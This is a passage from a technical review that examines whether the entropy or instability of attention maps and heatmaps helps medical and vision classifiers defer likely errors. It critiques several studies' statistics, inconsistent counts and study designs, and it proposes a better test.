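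Ranking quality varied a lot between training runs. Two ResNet-50 runs had the same accuracy, 96.49%, but the area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.0027 for one and 0.0204 for the other. This measure is very sensitive to confident errors. With 1,112 images, one error that the score ranks as the safest case adds about 0.007, so three such errors would more than account for the gap.

A second signal would help most with those confident errors, but Sharma's description suggests that the maps flag other cases. According to Sharma, the misclassified images with scattered or misplaced heat are the same ones that have high predictive entropy. If so, the maps flag errors that the deferral rule already catches.

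Sharma did not measure the scatter or its overlap with predictive entropy, although the necessary data were available. The ten runs together produced 413 wrong predictions (many presumably on the same images), and computing the entropy of the maps for those predictions would have required no new scans. It is harder to check whether the heat falls outside the lesion, because the images have a class label but no tumour outline, and 291 of the test images show no tumour.

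The deferral result has two other weaknesses. Sharma reports no risk-coverage curve for ordinary softmax confidence, so the benefit of the 20 dropout passes is unknown. The test images may also be too similar to the training images. Nearly half of the images in this public collection have at least one near-duplicate, and an early version of the study, which split the files at random, reached 98.9% accuracy. Sharma then kept near-duplicates in the same split. But the files have no patient identifiers, so different slices from one patient can still end up in both training and test data. This could make the deferral results look better than they would on new patients.

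### White blood cells: a large gap in map entropy

In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) measured the spread of their maps. Their system averages the class probabilities of three small convolutional networks, each run 20 times with dropout on, and also averages the networks' Grad-CAM maps. It sorts images of single cells into nine types, including two kinds of blast, the immature cells seen in leukaemia. The images came from 78 patients, and each patient's images were kept in a single split of the data. The test set had 3,205 images from 16 patients. The system classified about 99% of these images correctly, leaving about 32 errors.

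Normalised map entropy averaged 0.44 on correct predictions (standard deviation 0.08) and 0.79 on wrong ones (standard deviation 0.07). If both groups follow a normal distribution, these figures imply an almost perfect AUROC for errors:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{0.79-0.44}{\sqrt{0.08^2+0.07^2}}\right) = \Phi(3.29) = 0.9995$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Even so, more than half of the warnings would be false, because images the model got right are about a hundred times as common as errors. A threshold of 0.62, about midway between the averages, would flag 99% of the errors (about 32) and 1.2% of the correct images (about 39). A laboratory would probably accept that, since staff would find nearly every error by reviewing 71 of the 3,205 images. Sharma's rule deferred 5% of images and left half of the errors in place.

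The figures for each cell type give a reason to doubt this calculation:

| Cell type | Map entropy, correct | Map entropy, wrong | Overlap between networks' maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basophil | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Eosinophil | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Segmented neutrophil | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Normoblast | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Band neutrophil | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Lymphocyte | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
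| Monocyte | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Lymphoblast | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Myeloblast | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

The nine averages for correct images have a mean of 0.449 and a standard deviation of 0.086. For wrong images, the mean is 0.791 and the standard deviation is 0.077. Truncated to two decimals, these match the four numbers that Mehmood and colleagues give for the whole test set. So the 0.08 and 0.07 may well describe the variation between cell types, in which case they did not report the variation between individual images.

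That would change the result a great deal. If images of one cell type varied with a standard deviation of 0.15, the AUROC would be about 0.93, and the same threshold would catch 27 of the 32 errors but also flag about 470 correct images.

Wrong predictions had the higher average in all nine types, by between 0.27 and 0.37, so the overall gap can't come only from errors being more common in types that always have diffuse maps. But there were only 32 errors, an average of fewer than four per type. Precision and recall for lymphocytes both round to 1.00, so the average of 0.85 for lymphocyte errors may depend on a few cells.

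A single threshold would also affect the cell types unequally. Correctly classified myeloblasts average 0.58 in the paper's table but 0.67 in its text, which gives 0.62 for lymphoblasts. If the myeloblast average is 0.67, a threshold of 0.62 would probably flag most of the correctly classified myeloblasts.

Mehmood and colleagues decline to run a significance test because images from one patient resemble each other. A standard approximation for the effective sample size divides the number of images by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of images per patient and $\rho$ is the correlation between images from the same patient. At 200 images per patient, even a correlation of 0.05 gives a factor of 11, so the 3,205 images would carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. If most of the errors came from two or three patients with unusual staining, the entropy gap might reflect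 that staining.

### Agreement between the three networks

Mehmood and colleagues measured agreement by marking the area above half the peak value in each network's map and calculating the overlap for each pair of networks. The overlap averaged 0.71 and was lowest for the two kinds of blast. They take the average as a sign that the maps reflect real diagnostic features. They don't compare overlap between correct and incorrect predictions, so it is unknown whether disagreement between maps predicts errors.

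Disagreement between the three networks may nevertheless account for part of the entropy gap between right and wrong predictions, because the ensemble's map is an average of theirs. If each network put all its heat on a different one of 49 places, every individual map would have an entropy of 0, but the averaged map would have a normalised entropy of $\ln 3 / \ln 49 = 0.28$. An ensemble can measure disagreement from the class probabilities, without any heatmap.

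### What the entropy adds to confidence

Across the test images, map entropy and confidence had a correlation of −0.91. Some correlation is expected, since Grad-CAM uses the same features that produce the class score.

With a correlation of −0.91, a linear fit on confidence accounts for 83% of the variation in map entropy. The other 17% could be information about errors or noise. Suppose two normally distributed signals each detect errors with an AUROC of 0.921, and their correlation has a magnitude of 0.91 among both correct and incorrect predictions. The best combination of the two would raise the AUROC only to 0.926.

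However, the study calculates the correlation across all predictions, and nearly all of them are correct. Based on the reported means and standard deviations, correctness accounts for only about 16% of the variation in map entropy. Most of the correlation must therefore come from differences among correctly classified cells, such as between an easy basophil and a difficult myeloblast. Among the errors alone, entropy and confidence could be strongly correlated or hardly correlated at all.

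Mehmood and colleagues don't test what entropy adds to confidence or report an AUROC for confidence alone. But they describe confident errors as extremely rare and often due to unusual images, such as two overlapping cells. If that is right, low confidence would already flag most errors, leaving few for the map to identify.

The paper gives a second correlation, 0.96, but defines it in two ways. A table describes it as the correlation between confidence and map focus, while the text describes it as the correlation between a composite of those two and prediction accuracy. Neither version shows whether the map improves on confidence.

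### Counts that don't add up

The blood-cell paper includes a figure labelled as a risk-coverage curve, but it defines risk as one minus coverage. The curve is therefore a straight line for any model, including one that guesses, and gives no information about how many errors remain after deferral.

The curve comes from conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels, sized so that it contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. Coverage in this method usually means how often the set contains the right label. Mehmood and colleagues also tested the method on 1,000 images from an outside collection, with a target of 95%. The system returned one label for 882 images, several for 64 and none for 54, and they report coverage of 94.6%.

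Since 882 and 64 add up to 946, every set with at least one label must have contained the right one. The same holds at the two other targets. The classifier was wrong on about 6% of images from this collection, so all of those errors would have to fall among the 118 images with several labels or none. Deferring those 118 images would then catch every error. Alternatively, the calculation may have counted every non-empty set as a success, whether or not it contained the right label.

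Another analysis sorts the test images by whether the heat was in the right place and whether the prediction was right. Of all 3,205 images, 0.9% had heat in the wrong place and a correct prediction, and 0.6% had heat in the wrong place and a wrong prediction. Together these are about 48 images, but the paper discusses the causes of 110 such cases. The same breakdown puts wrong predictions at 2.4%, or 77 images, more than twice the 32 that 99% accuracy implies. If the percentages are right, the heat was in the right place in three-quarters of the errors, so a rule based on location would miss most of them.

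The expert ratings have a similar problem. Three haematopathologists each rated 50 different maps. Of these 150 maps, 15 belonged to wrong predictions. The experts saw the cell, the heatmap, the predicted type and the confidence. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 4.3 for whether the heatmap highlighted relevant regions and 3.8 for whether it increased their trust. They then learned the true cell type, and only after that answered whether the map had changed their trust.

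Mehmood and colleagues report that trust fell in 9 of the 15 wrong cases, and they credit the map with flagging these errors. But in their totals for all 150 cases, trust rose in 130, stayed the same in 18 and fell in 2, so the two counts of decreases can't both be right. Even if trust did fall in nine cases, the raters already knew that the prediction was wrong, which is reason enough to trust it less. If the totals are correct, trust stayed the same or rose in at least 13 of the 15 wrong cases, which would be worrying for anyone who wants to use heatmaps to catch errors.

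### Different results on other images

The entropy gap does not appear in every study. *Optimised Deep Learning for Gastrointestinal Polyp Classification* applied the same measure, normalised entropy of Grad-CAM maps, to 500 endoscopy images. The maps for wrong predictions were, if anything, slightly more focused. Average entropy was 0.850 for correct predictions and 0.840 for wrong ones with a vision transformer, and 0.930 and 0.897 with EfficientNet-B3, a convolutional network.

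Absolute entropy values also differ between tasks. Correctly classified endoscopy images had higher average entropy than misclassified blood cells, so the threshold of 0.62 would probably flag almost every endoscopy image. Using map entropy for deferral requires setting the threshold on labelled cases from the same task and model.

On abdominal CT slices, map entropy fell as uncertainty rose, the reverse of the relation in blood cells. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) compared map entropy with the number of labels in the prediction set, which grows as the model becomes less certain. Over 1,000 images, the rank correlation was −0.303, so less certain predictions tended to have more focused maps. Average entropy differed only slightly, at 15.37 for sets with one label and 15.16 for larger sets. A rule that defers predictions with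 diffuse maps would need the opposite relation, although the study compares entropy with uncertainty rather than with errors.

The paper interprets the focused maps as a sign that the model attends to ambiguous anatomy. That explanation is reasonable, but so is the one for scattered heatmaps in misclassified blood cells. When either pattern can count as evidence that the maps behave sensibly, researchers need to state which one they expect before they look at the data.

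How a network is trained may also matter. *Evidential Deep Learning with conditional entropy for glaucoma detection* (2026) computed a focus index from Grad-CAM maps of retinal photographs. The index clearly separated right from wrong predictions for evidential networks, which output an amount of evidence for each class, but not for ensembles, temperature scaling or Monte Carlo dropout. In the missed glaucoma cases the paper illustrates, the evidential network's heat was away from the optic disc but relatively localised. An entropy threshold could easily accept such a map as safe, though a physician who knows where to look might reject it.

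### Rectal cancer: do physicians' judgements of the map help?

Kobayashi, Takamizawa and colleagues (2023) tested whether attention maps match physicians' judgement in *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?* They hypothesised that a good attention map agrees with what physicians consider relevant, and that this agreement should make it easier to tell reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

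Their model is a transformer that combines an MRI scan with 18 clinical variables, such as age, tumour depth and lymph node size, to predict whether rectal cancer has spread to the pelvic lymph nodes. The true answer comes from examining tissue removed in surgery. The researchers trained the model on 661 patients, validated it on 60 and tested it on 100, all from one institution.

The task is hard. The model was right for 60 of the 100 test patients, while predicting "no spread" for everyone would have been right for 57.

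To estimate uncertainty, the researchers gave the model 100 randomly shifted or mirrored versions of each scan and computed the variance of its predictions. They made the maps with a method that combines attention weights with gradients, so each map relates to a particular class. A radiologist, a colorectal surgeon and a radiation oncologist agreed on a score for each MRI map without knowing the patient's true result. A score of 1 meant that the heat was mainly in the lymph node area, 2 meant that other regions had a similar amount, and 3 meant that other regions had more. Only 18 of the 100 test maps scored 1, while 38 scored 3.

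The physicians ranked all 18 clinical variables by relevance, and the researchers correlated this ranking with the model's attention for each patient. The average correlation was 0.11, so the model's attention had little in common with the physicians' ranking.

Neither kind of agreement predicted errors. In the test patients, the correlation with correctness was 0.03 for the MRI score and −0.03 for the clinical variables. Because 1 is the best MRI score, a useful correlation there would be negative. With 100 patients, the 95% confidence interval around 0.03 runs from about −0.17 to 0.22, so a weak negative correlation is still possible.

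Kobayashi and colleagues then tested whether the agreement scores improved on the variance of the predictions alone. They used the 60 validation patients to fit two logistic regressions that estimate the chance of an error, one using only the variance and the other also using both agreement scores. In the test patients, the estimated uncertainty correlated with correctness at −0.30 without the agreement scores and at −0.28 with them. If the scores were useful, adding them should have made the correlation more negative.

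Adding the agreement scores may even have worsened the ranking of patients by uncertainty. Among the 20 test patients with the lowest uncertainty by variance alone, the model separated patients with and without spread with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.68 for all 100. With the agreement scores included, the AUROC stayed between 0.68 and 0.79 in every subgroup. These AUROCs measure how well the model detected spread, not how well uncertainty predicted errors, and 20 patients is a very small group. The validation set contained only 18 errors, so the regression could easily have learned a chance pattern from the two extra inputs.

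The results therefore did not confirm the hypothesis. In the 2024 journal version, Kobayashi and colleagues again report no significant advantage from adding the physicians' judgement, and warn that convincing maps could lead physicians to rely on uncertain predictions.

This is good evidence against a large benefit from agreement in this model, but the study did not test map entropy, which ignores location. A benefit might also be easier to find in a more accurate model. Even a positive result would have had limited use for deferral, because three specialists had to inspect every map, whereas deferral is meant to send only some cases to experts.

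### A test that would settle the matter

None of the three designs can show whether map entropy improves deferral:

| | Brain tumours | White blood cells | Rectal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | 1,112 images, patients unknown | 3,205 images from 16 patients | 100 patients |
| Errors | About 40 per run | About 32, or 77 by another count | 40 |
| What the study assessed in the maps | Scatter, by eye | Entropy | Location, judged by physicians |
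| Measured comparison with errors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test of added value | No | No | Yes, beyond the variance of predictions |
| Results after deferral | Yes, without the maps | No | Yes, with and without the physicians' scores |

A better study would combine the entropy measurements from the blood-cell study with the statistical design of the rectal cancer study. It would divide the patients into three groups: one to train the classifier, one to fit an error detector and one for the final test. For each image in the last two groups, it would record the confidence $c$, the map entropy $h$ and whether the prediction was wrong. The error detector could then be a logistic regression:

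$$\ln\frac{P(\text{error})}{1-P(\text{error})} = \beta_0 + f(c) + \beta_1 h$$

The baseline is the same formula without the last term. The function $f$ should be a flexible curve rather than a straight line, because error rates may rise sharply once confidence drops below some level. With a straight line, entropy that closely follows confidence could improve the fit just by capturing that bend.

Both versions should also include the predicted cell type or diagnosis, which is available at the time of the deferral decision. Myeloblasts have more diffuse maps than basophils, so without this control, entropy might only indicate which cell types are difficult.

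The main result should be selective risk in the test patients. Both detectors would defer the same share of images, say 5%, and the study would report how many errors remain among the rest. For confidence intervals, the researchers would resample whole patients rather than single images. Chapagai and colleagues made this kind of comparison on chest X-rays, using a score for where the heat falls in the image. The same comparison with entropy on blood cells would show whether the large gap there has any practical value.

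Showing that adding entropy to confidence catches more errors than confidence alone would take far more errors than any of the three studies had. Suppose adding entropy catches eight errors that confidence alone misses, but misses two that confidence alone catches. A sign test gives a p-value of 0.11, so even an improvement of this size could be chance.

The researchers could make a better attempt with the existing blood-cell images. They could rotate the test group through all 78 patients, each time retraining the networks only on patients outside that group. At 99% accuracy, the networks would misclassify about 160 of the 16,027 images, five times as many as in the original test set.

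## Reasons other than doubt for spread-out attention

Maps for wrong predictions were far more diffuse than maps for right ones in the blood-cell study, but slightly more focused in the endoscopy study. This conflict is less surprising given that entropy measures roughly how many places share the weight. Doubt may raise that number, but so may a large object, a disease that affects the whole organ, or a network design that keeps all the weights close together. A network can also put nearly all its weight on a single wrong place.

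### Diffuse attention for a diffuse disease

*A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification* (Deenadayalan, Shantharajah and Ramu, 2026) describes a network that sorts brain MRI slices by stage of Alzheimer's disease. The network reduces each slice to an 8 by 8 grid, and an attention layer gives each of the 64 cells a weight. The classifier uses the weighted average of the cells, so the attention map consists of weights the network used to classify the slice. In the main training run, the network classified 95.9% of 960 test slices correctly.

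The paper gives the entropy of four maps, one from a correctly classified slice of each stage. Attention spread equally over 64 cells would have an entropy of 4.16 nats. The third column of the table below converts each entropy $H$ into $e^H$, the number of cells that would give the same entropy if they shared the weight equally.

| Stage | Entropy of one slice | Equivalent number of cells | Errors in the test set |
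|---|---|---|---|
| No dementia | 3.47 | 32 | 4 of 480 (0.8%) |
| Very mild | 3.92 | 50 | 25 of 336 (7.4%) |
| Mild | 3.04 | 21 | 10 of 135 (7.4%) |
| Moderate | 3.22 | 25 | 0 of 9 |

Deenadayalan and colleagues attribute the differences to the disease. Very mild dementia leaves subtle signs in many places, so the network has to gather evidence from most of the image. The later stages bring large changes in particular structures, such as enlarged ventricles, so a few cells are enough. On this reading, a well-functioning network should produce a diffuse map for a very mild case.

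Doubt would explain the same numbers. Of the network's 39 errors, 23 were very mild cases that it labeled as no dementia, so uncertainty about very mild cases would be justified.

The error rates do not support either explanation over the other. Very mild dementia has the highest entropy in the table and mild dementia the lowest, yet the network misclassified 7.4% of the slices in both groups. If these four maps are typical, a rule that defers cases with diffuse maps would send many very mild cases to a doctor and accept the network's predictions for the mild ones, although both groups need review equally often.

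But four maps can't establish what is typical, and none of them is from a misclassified slice. It would be better to compare maps from the 25 misclassified very mild slices with maps from the 311 correctly classified ones. If the disease explains the entropy, both groups should have diffuse maps, whereas if doubt explains it, the misclassified slices should have more diffuse maps. Deenadayalan and colleagues show an average map for each stage, so they had already computed maps for the whole test set, and this comparison would have taken little extra work.

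The network itself is also hard to trust. For 91% of the test slices, the training set contains a nearly identical slice. When the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds, including the one used in the main run, accuracy ranged from 29% to 53%. They have not been able to explain why these results differ from the main run's. The four maps therefore come from a single run that nobody has reproduced.

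### How many glimpses an image needs

In *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the connection between focused attention and easy images on far more images, using everyday photographs. Their method imitated the way human eyes jump from one spot to another. They ran a vision transformer called DINO on each full image and took its attention map over 196 patches. Then they hid the image and revealed it in up to ten glimpses, each a small square around the highest remaining attention value. After each glimpse, the model classified the visible parts.

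They expected images with focused maps to need fewer glimpses. If most of the weight lies on one compact object, one or two glimpses should reveal it. A system could then use the map's entropy to decide in advance how many glimpses to take.

The relationship went in the expected direction but was slight. Some images with focused maps needed many glimpses even though the first one contained the whole object. Dallain and colleagues suggest that the model needed the surroundings to tell similar classes apart, or that cropping interfered with recognition. The model recognised other images almost at once despite their diffuse maps. The researchers concluded that the results contradict their idea that entropy could reliably predict how much of an image the model needs.

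Very focused maps did carry some information. Among the images that the model recognised in full but never from the glimpses, no map had an entropy below 6.0 (presumably in bits, since the maximum for 196 patches is 7.6 bits but only 5.3 nats). The model's output also tracked difficulty, as images that needed few glimpses tended to be the ones it classified with the greatest certainty when it saw the whole picture. The study doesn't compare the two signals directly, but a system that has already classified the full image has that certainty without further computation.

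A scattered map can even be more useful than a concentrated one. Dallain and colleagues also chose glimpses with a model trained to predict where people look, which produces smooth maps with a single peak. DINO's maps often highlight several separate regions, and glimpses based on them gave accuracy about five percentage points higher. The researchers think this may be because each region can hold a different piece of evidence.

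*Active Visual Exploration Based on Attention-Map Entropy* (Pardyl, Rypeść et al., 2023) proposed using attention entropy to choose glimpses. The model receives only parts of a scene and takes its next glimpse where its attention entropy is highest. This is an easier use of entropy than deferral because it compares places within one image, whereas deferral compares images that can differ in object size, amount of background and kind of evidence.

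### Which queries need step-by-step reasoning

Entropy did much better in *Attention Maps Know When to Think* (Cho, Jun and colleagues, 2026), a study of vision-language models on reasoning segmentation. In this task, a model must outline an object that a question describes indirectly, such as the part of a shoe that makes the wearer taller. Prompting the model to reason step by step helps with some questions, but with others it leads the model away from an object it would have found without such reasoning.

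Their method uses the attention map to determine whether the model should reason before it answers. It takes the weights from a special start token to the 900 image patches, averages them over heads, and computes the entropy in the three layers where entropy varies most between inputs. The model reasons first if the average over those layers reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers sort the entropies of 1,000 unlabelled examples in ascending order and find the second bend in the curve. For their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the threshold is 6.21 nats, equivalent to even attention over about 500 of the 900 patches, so a map that covers half of the image can still count as focused.

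They score an outline by its overlap with the correct one: the area common to both, divided by the area that either covers. On the test questions, the results were as follows:

| When the model reasons | Share of questions | Average overlap | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 58.0% | 3.2 |
| When entropy reaches the threshold | 35% | 64.0% | 4.4 |
| Always | 100% | 60.7% | 9.9 |

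Picking 35% of the questions at random would give an expected overlap of about 59%, so picking them by entropy adds around five points. Across questions, the rank correlation between entropy and the gain in overlap from reasoning was 0.60. Entropy predicted whether reasoning would help at all with an AUROC of 0.870.

Part of the entropy reflects the size of the object. If a model spreads its attention evenly over exactly the right patches, the map has an entropy of 2.2 nats when the object covers 9 patches and 6.0 nats when it covers 400. In the study, entropy and object size had a rank correlation of 0.42. However, size explains little of the main result, because the correlation between entropy and the gain from reasoning was still 0.57 after the researchers controlled for object size.

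The thresholds range from 5.09 to 6.32 nats across the seven models that Cho and colleagues used. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a threshold of 6.21, while two models made by training it further have thresholds of 5.95 and 6.32. Further training can therefore change which entropy counts as high.

### A difficult question and a wrong answer

Cho and colleagues describe entropy as a measure of difficulty. Deferral requires the probability that a particular answer is wrong, which is different from difficulty because a model can answer a hard question correctly or an easy one incorrectly.

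In one of their failure cases, the map is sharply focused on the wrong region, so the entropy is low and the method skips the reasoning. The model answers incorrectly, and it still does when forced to reason, which suggests that it misperceived the image or lacked the necessary knowledge. Low entropy correctly predicted that reasoning wouldn't help, but a deferral rule based on entropy would have accepted the wrong answer.

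The AUROC of 0.870 can leave out such cases because its calculation excludes questions on which both attempts have the same overlap. If the model misses the object completely both times, both overlaps are zero, so the question is excluded.

One comparison in the study is close to error prediction. The researchers ran the model without reasoning on 1,000 examples and labelled an example difficult if the overlap was 0.5 or lower, which amounts to a wrong answer. The difficult examples had significantly higher entropy, but with this many examples, a very small difference can be significant. If 300 were difficult, an AUROC of 0.54 would give a p-value below 0.05. Cho and colleagues don't report an AUROC for errors or a comparison with the model's confidence.

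A measure of difficulty alone can still score well on a test of error detection. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, getting 30% of the 500 hard ones wrong and 5% of the 500 easy ones. If entropy identifies the hard questions perfectly but contains no other information, its AUROC for errors is 0.72, which would beat many of the confidence scores in the medical studies. But a hospital that can review only 100 answers would have to pick them at random from the hard questions, and would find about 30 of the 175 errors. With a signal that separated right from wrong answers among the hard questions, it could find up to 100.

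Difficulty can often be estimated with less computation from other sources, such as the wording of the question, which Khanmohammadi and colleagues' text classifier used. Researchers should compare right and wrong answers to questions of similar difficulty about objects of similar size to find out whether entropy provides more than an estimate of difficulty.

### No fixed direction in segmentation

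Tabib, Bayzid and Rahman (2026), in *DeCoDrift*, state that entropy has "no universally correct direction", because concentrated attention can mean that the model has locked onto either the right object or a distractor, and diffuse attention can come from uncertainty or from legitimate use of context.

Tabib and colleagues studied the Segment Anything Model, which outlines whatever object a user indicates with a point or a box. Researchers often use it in a loop to follow an object through a stack of images, taking the outline from one step as the prompt for the next, so small errors can build up. The team recorded attention in the decoder, the part of the model that draws the outline, while the model traced mitochondria through electron microscope images of rat brain. They compared the ordinary loop with one that received prompts derived from the correct outlines.

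In the loop with correct prompts, entropy had a correlation of 0.967 with outline quality, so slices with more diffuse attention tended to have better outlines. A rule that deferred slices with diffuse maps would have deferred the slices with the best outlines. In the ordinary loop, the one people can use in practice, neither entropy nor any of the other measures correlated significantly with the average quality of a slice's outlines.

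Even the 0.967 figure is weak evidence, because it comes from averages over just eight neighbouring slices. With correct prompts, quality also fell with distance from the starting slice, so anything that changed steadily through the stack would correlate with it. Results for another of their measures, the map's drift from its starting position, indicate how much the averaging matters. With correct prompts, drift had a correlation with quality of −0.991 across slices but only −0.41 across individual outlines. In the ordinary loop, the correlation across individual outlines was weaker than 0.10, though still statistically significant because there were so many outlines. Tabib and colleagues don't report the correlation between entropy and quality across individual outlines, which is the one that matters for deciding which outlines to defer.

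They also report that attention overlapped very little with the object, even in the better loop, and infer that the decoder relies on boundaries and surroundings. This may be true, but their overlap score would be low wherever the attention fell, because it compares weights that sum to 1 with a mask in which every cell of the object counts as 1. A map with all its weight on a 20-cell object would score 2/21, or 0.095. The observed averages were 0.059 and 0.089.

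### Weight on patches with nothing to see

An attention head's weights must sum to 1, so it has to assign weight even when nothing in the input is relevant. This weight reflects neither evidence nor doubt. In language models, much of it goes to the first token, whatever that token is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023).

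Vision transformers have a related problem. In the same year, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues reported in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that several large models give a few image patches vectors about ten times as long as the others. These patches mostly lie in uniform background. Their vectors hold less information about the patch's own position and pixels than ordinary patch vectors do, but more about the whole image. The models seem to reuse redundant patches as storage, and the attention map then shows bright spots on empty sky or a blank wall.

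Outliers can raise or lower a map's entropy without any change in the model's certainty. A map of 196 patches with completely even weights has a normalised entropy of 1. If one background patch becomes a sink and takes 60% of the weight, the normalised entropy drops to 0.53, and the map looks fairly focused even though it contains no information about location. A map with 90% of its weight on a lesion and the rest spread evenly has a normalised entropy of 0.16. If four background patches take 20% each and the other weights shrink in proportion, the value rises to 0.34.

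Darcet and colleagues address this by training the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, that can serve as storage instead of the patches. In 2025, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues found that an extra token can do much the same without retraining if the unusually large activations are moved to it while the model runs. Both methods clean up the attention maps without reducing accuracy. The same architecture can therefore produce quite different attention entropies at about the same error rate.

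The studies above avoid only part of this problem. Dallain and colleagues point out that attention maps can be noisy in some models, but not in DINO. Cho and colleagues compute the weights over image patches alone, which removes any sink among the text tokens but not in the image background.

Network design can also limit the entropy directly. In an earlier version of the Alzheimer's network, a function called tanh squeezed every attention score into the range from −1 to 1 just before softmax, so the largest weight could be at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the smallest. With 64 cells, the lowest possible entropy under this limit is 3.68 nats, which occurs when 13 cells have the large weight and 51 have the small one. Three of the four values in the later paper, including the 3.04 for mild dementia, are below this minimum, so the earlier version could not have produced them for any image.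 Deenadayalan and colleagues noticed the problem and moved the function.

Processing an attention map can make the attention look more concentrated than it was. Before calculating entropy, Tabib and colleagues subtract the map's smallest value from every value and rescale the result. Weights of 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24 are almost even, with 99.8% of the maximum entropy. After the subtraction, only the first weight is above zero, so the entropy is 0.

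Researchers who want to use entropy as a warning signal can check for these effects on existing data. They can drop the outlier patches, rescale the remaining weights only so that they sum to 1, and recompute the entropy to see whether it still differs between right and wrong predictions.

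## Attention maps that change between runs or under shifted inputs

Unlike entropy, instability takes at least two maps of the same input to measure. Even with only two patches, a map can be diffuse and stable or focused and unstable:

| | First map | Second map | Normalised entropy of each map | Normalised entropy of their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse and stable | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
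| Focused and unstable | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The averaged maps are identical, so they don't show whether the individual maps disagree. The averaged map in the blood-cell study has the same problem. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual maps from the entropy of the averaged map isolates the disagreement, as mutual information does for class probabilities. The difference is 0 in the first row and 0.71 in the second.

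### Three ways to get a second map

Monte Carlo dropout requires the least extra computation if the network already contains dropout layers, because every pass produces an attention map as well as a prediction. How much the maps vary depends on the dropout rate, so a threshold set at one rate does not work at another.

Researchers can also compare maps from separately trained networks, which tests whether the training data determine where a network looks.

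The third option is to change the input slightly, for example with noise, blur or a small shift. If a shift moves an object from the first patch to the second, a good map should move with it. The maps would then fall in the table's "focused and unstable" row even though the network followed the object perfectly, so researchers have to shift the second map back before comparing them. Routine image preparation may matter too, since the systematic review *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that heatmaps can be sensitive to preprocessing.

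### Repeatability on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared heatmaps from separately trained networks. For each of two tasks, detecting collapsed lungs and detecting pneumonia, they trained InceptionV3 twice and DenseNet121 once. They made heatmaps with eight methods and scored how similar the maps were with the structural similarity index, which they treat as running from 0 to 1.

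For collapsed lungs, the similarity between maps from the two InceptionV3 networks ranged from 0.18 with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, to 0.64 with XRAI, which scores whole regions. For pneumonia, the same two methods gave 0.27 and 0.84. Grad-CAM scored below 0.5 for collapsed lungs and above 0.5 for pneumonia. Similarity between maps from the two different network designs was usually lower.

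All eight methods used the same networks and test images, so the difference between 0.18 and 0.64 comes from the choice of method alone. A hospital would judge the same classifier very unstable using SmoothGrad but fairly stable using XRAI.

High stability doesn't necessarily mean that a map reflects what the network has learned, either. When Arun and colleagues replaced all of a network's learned weights with random ones, its XRAI maps still resembled the originals more than maps of two randomly chosen images resemble each other. Part of XRAI's stability may therefore come from outlines in the X-ray, which don't depend on the network's training.

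Even for a single network, maps can differ depending on the method used to make them. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared methods on 20 glaucoma classifiers. Grad-CAM maps correlated only weakly with maps that other methods made from the same classifier.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier findings that adversarial changes to an input can alter a heatmap even when they are too small to see. *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely changes in heatmaps follow changes in predictions when images are subtly altered. On chest X-rays, the best of seven methods reached a correlation of 0.25 on the sensitivity test (the map should change when the prediction does) and 0.12 on the robustness test (the map should stay the same when the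 prediction does).

Zhang and colleagues also tested a prototype from a commercial vendor. Their changes to the images reduced its AUROC by 8.6% without affecting the heatmaps, so a monitor that relied on changes in the maps would have missed this failure. The radiologists couldn't reliably pick out the altered images either, and were right less than 45% of the time. These changes were deliberate, though, so the correlations may be different for ordinary variation between scanners.

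### When the map changes and the prediction doesn't

An attention layer's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so weight can move between patches without changing the output. In the two-patch example, the output is $0.95\,v_1 + 0.05\,v_2$ in the first run and $0.05\,v_1 + 0.95\,v_2$ in the second. If both patches lie inside the same tumour, $v_1$ and $v_2$ may be almost identical, in which case the two outputs are too.

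Separately trained networks can also learn different features that work equally well. Suppose two networks detect heart failure on chest X-rays, one from an enlarged heart and the other from fluid in the lungs. If most patients in the training data have both signs, a network can learn to rely on either. For a new patient with both signs, both networks give the right answer, but their maps don't overlap. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that maps need not agree across models, although they consider some agreement desirable.

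This kind of instability could be highest for the easiest patients, because they have the most signs that a network could rely on. For a patient with only an enlarged heart, the two networks would probably give different probabilities, so an ensemble's disagreement score would already flag the case.

To find out whether instability helps identify errors, researchers would have to record how much the map changed for each image, how much the predicted probabilities changed, and whether the prediction was wrong. The change in probabilities is the right baseline because the same repeated runs provide it without extra computation. Arun and colleagues don't relate changes in the maps to errors, and Zhang and colleagues relate them to changes in predictions. The papers on three systems that build uncertainty or drift into the use of attention and heatmaps don't make this comparison either.

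### Attention weights with learned noise

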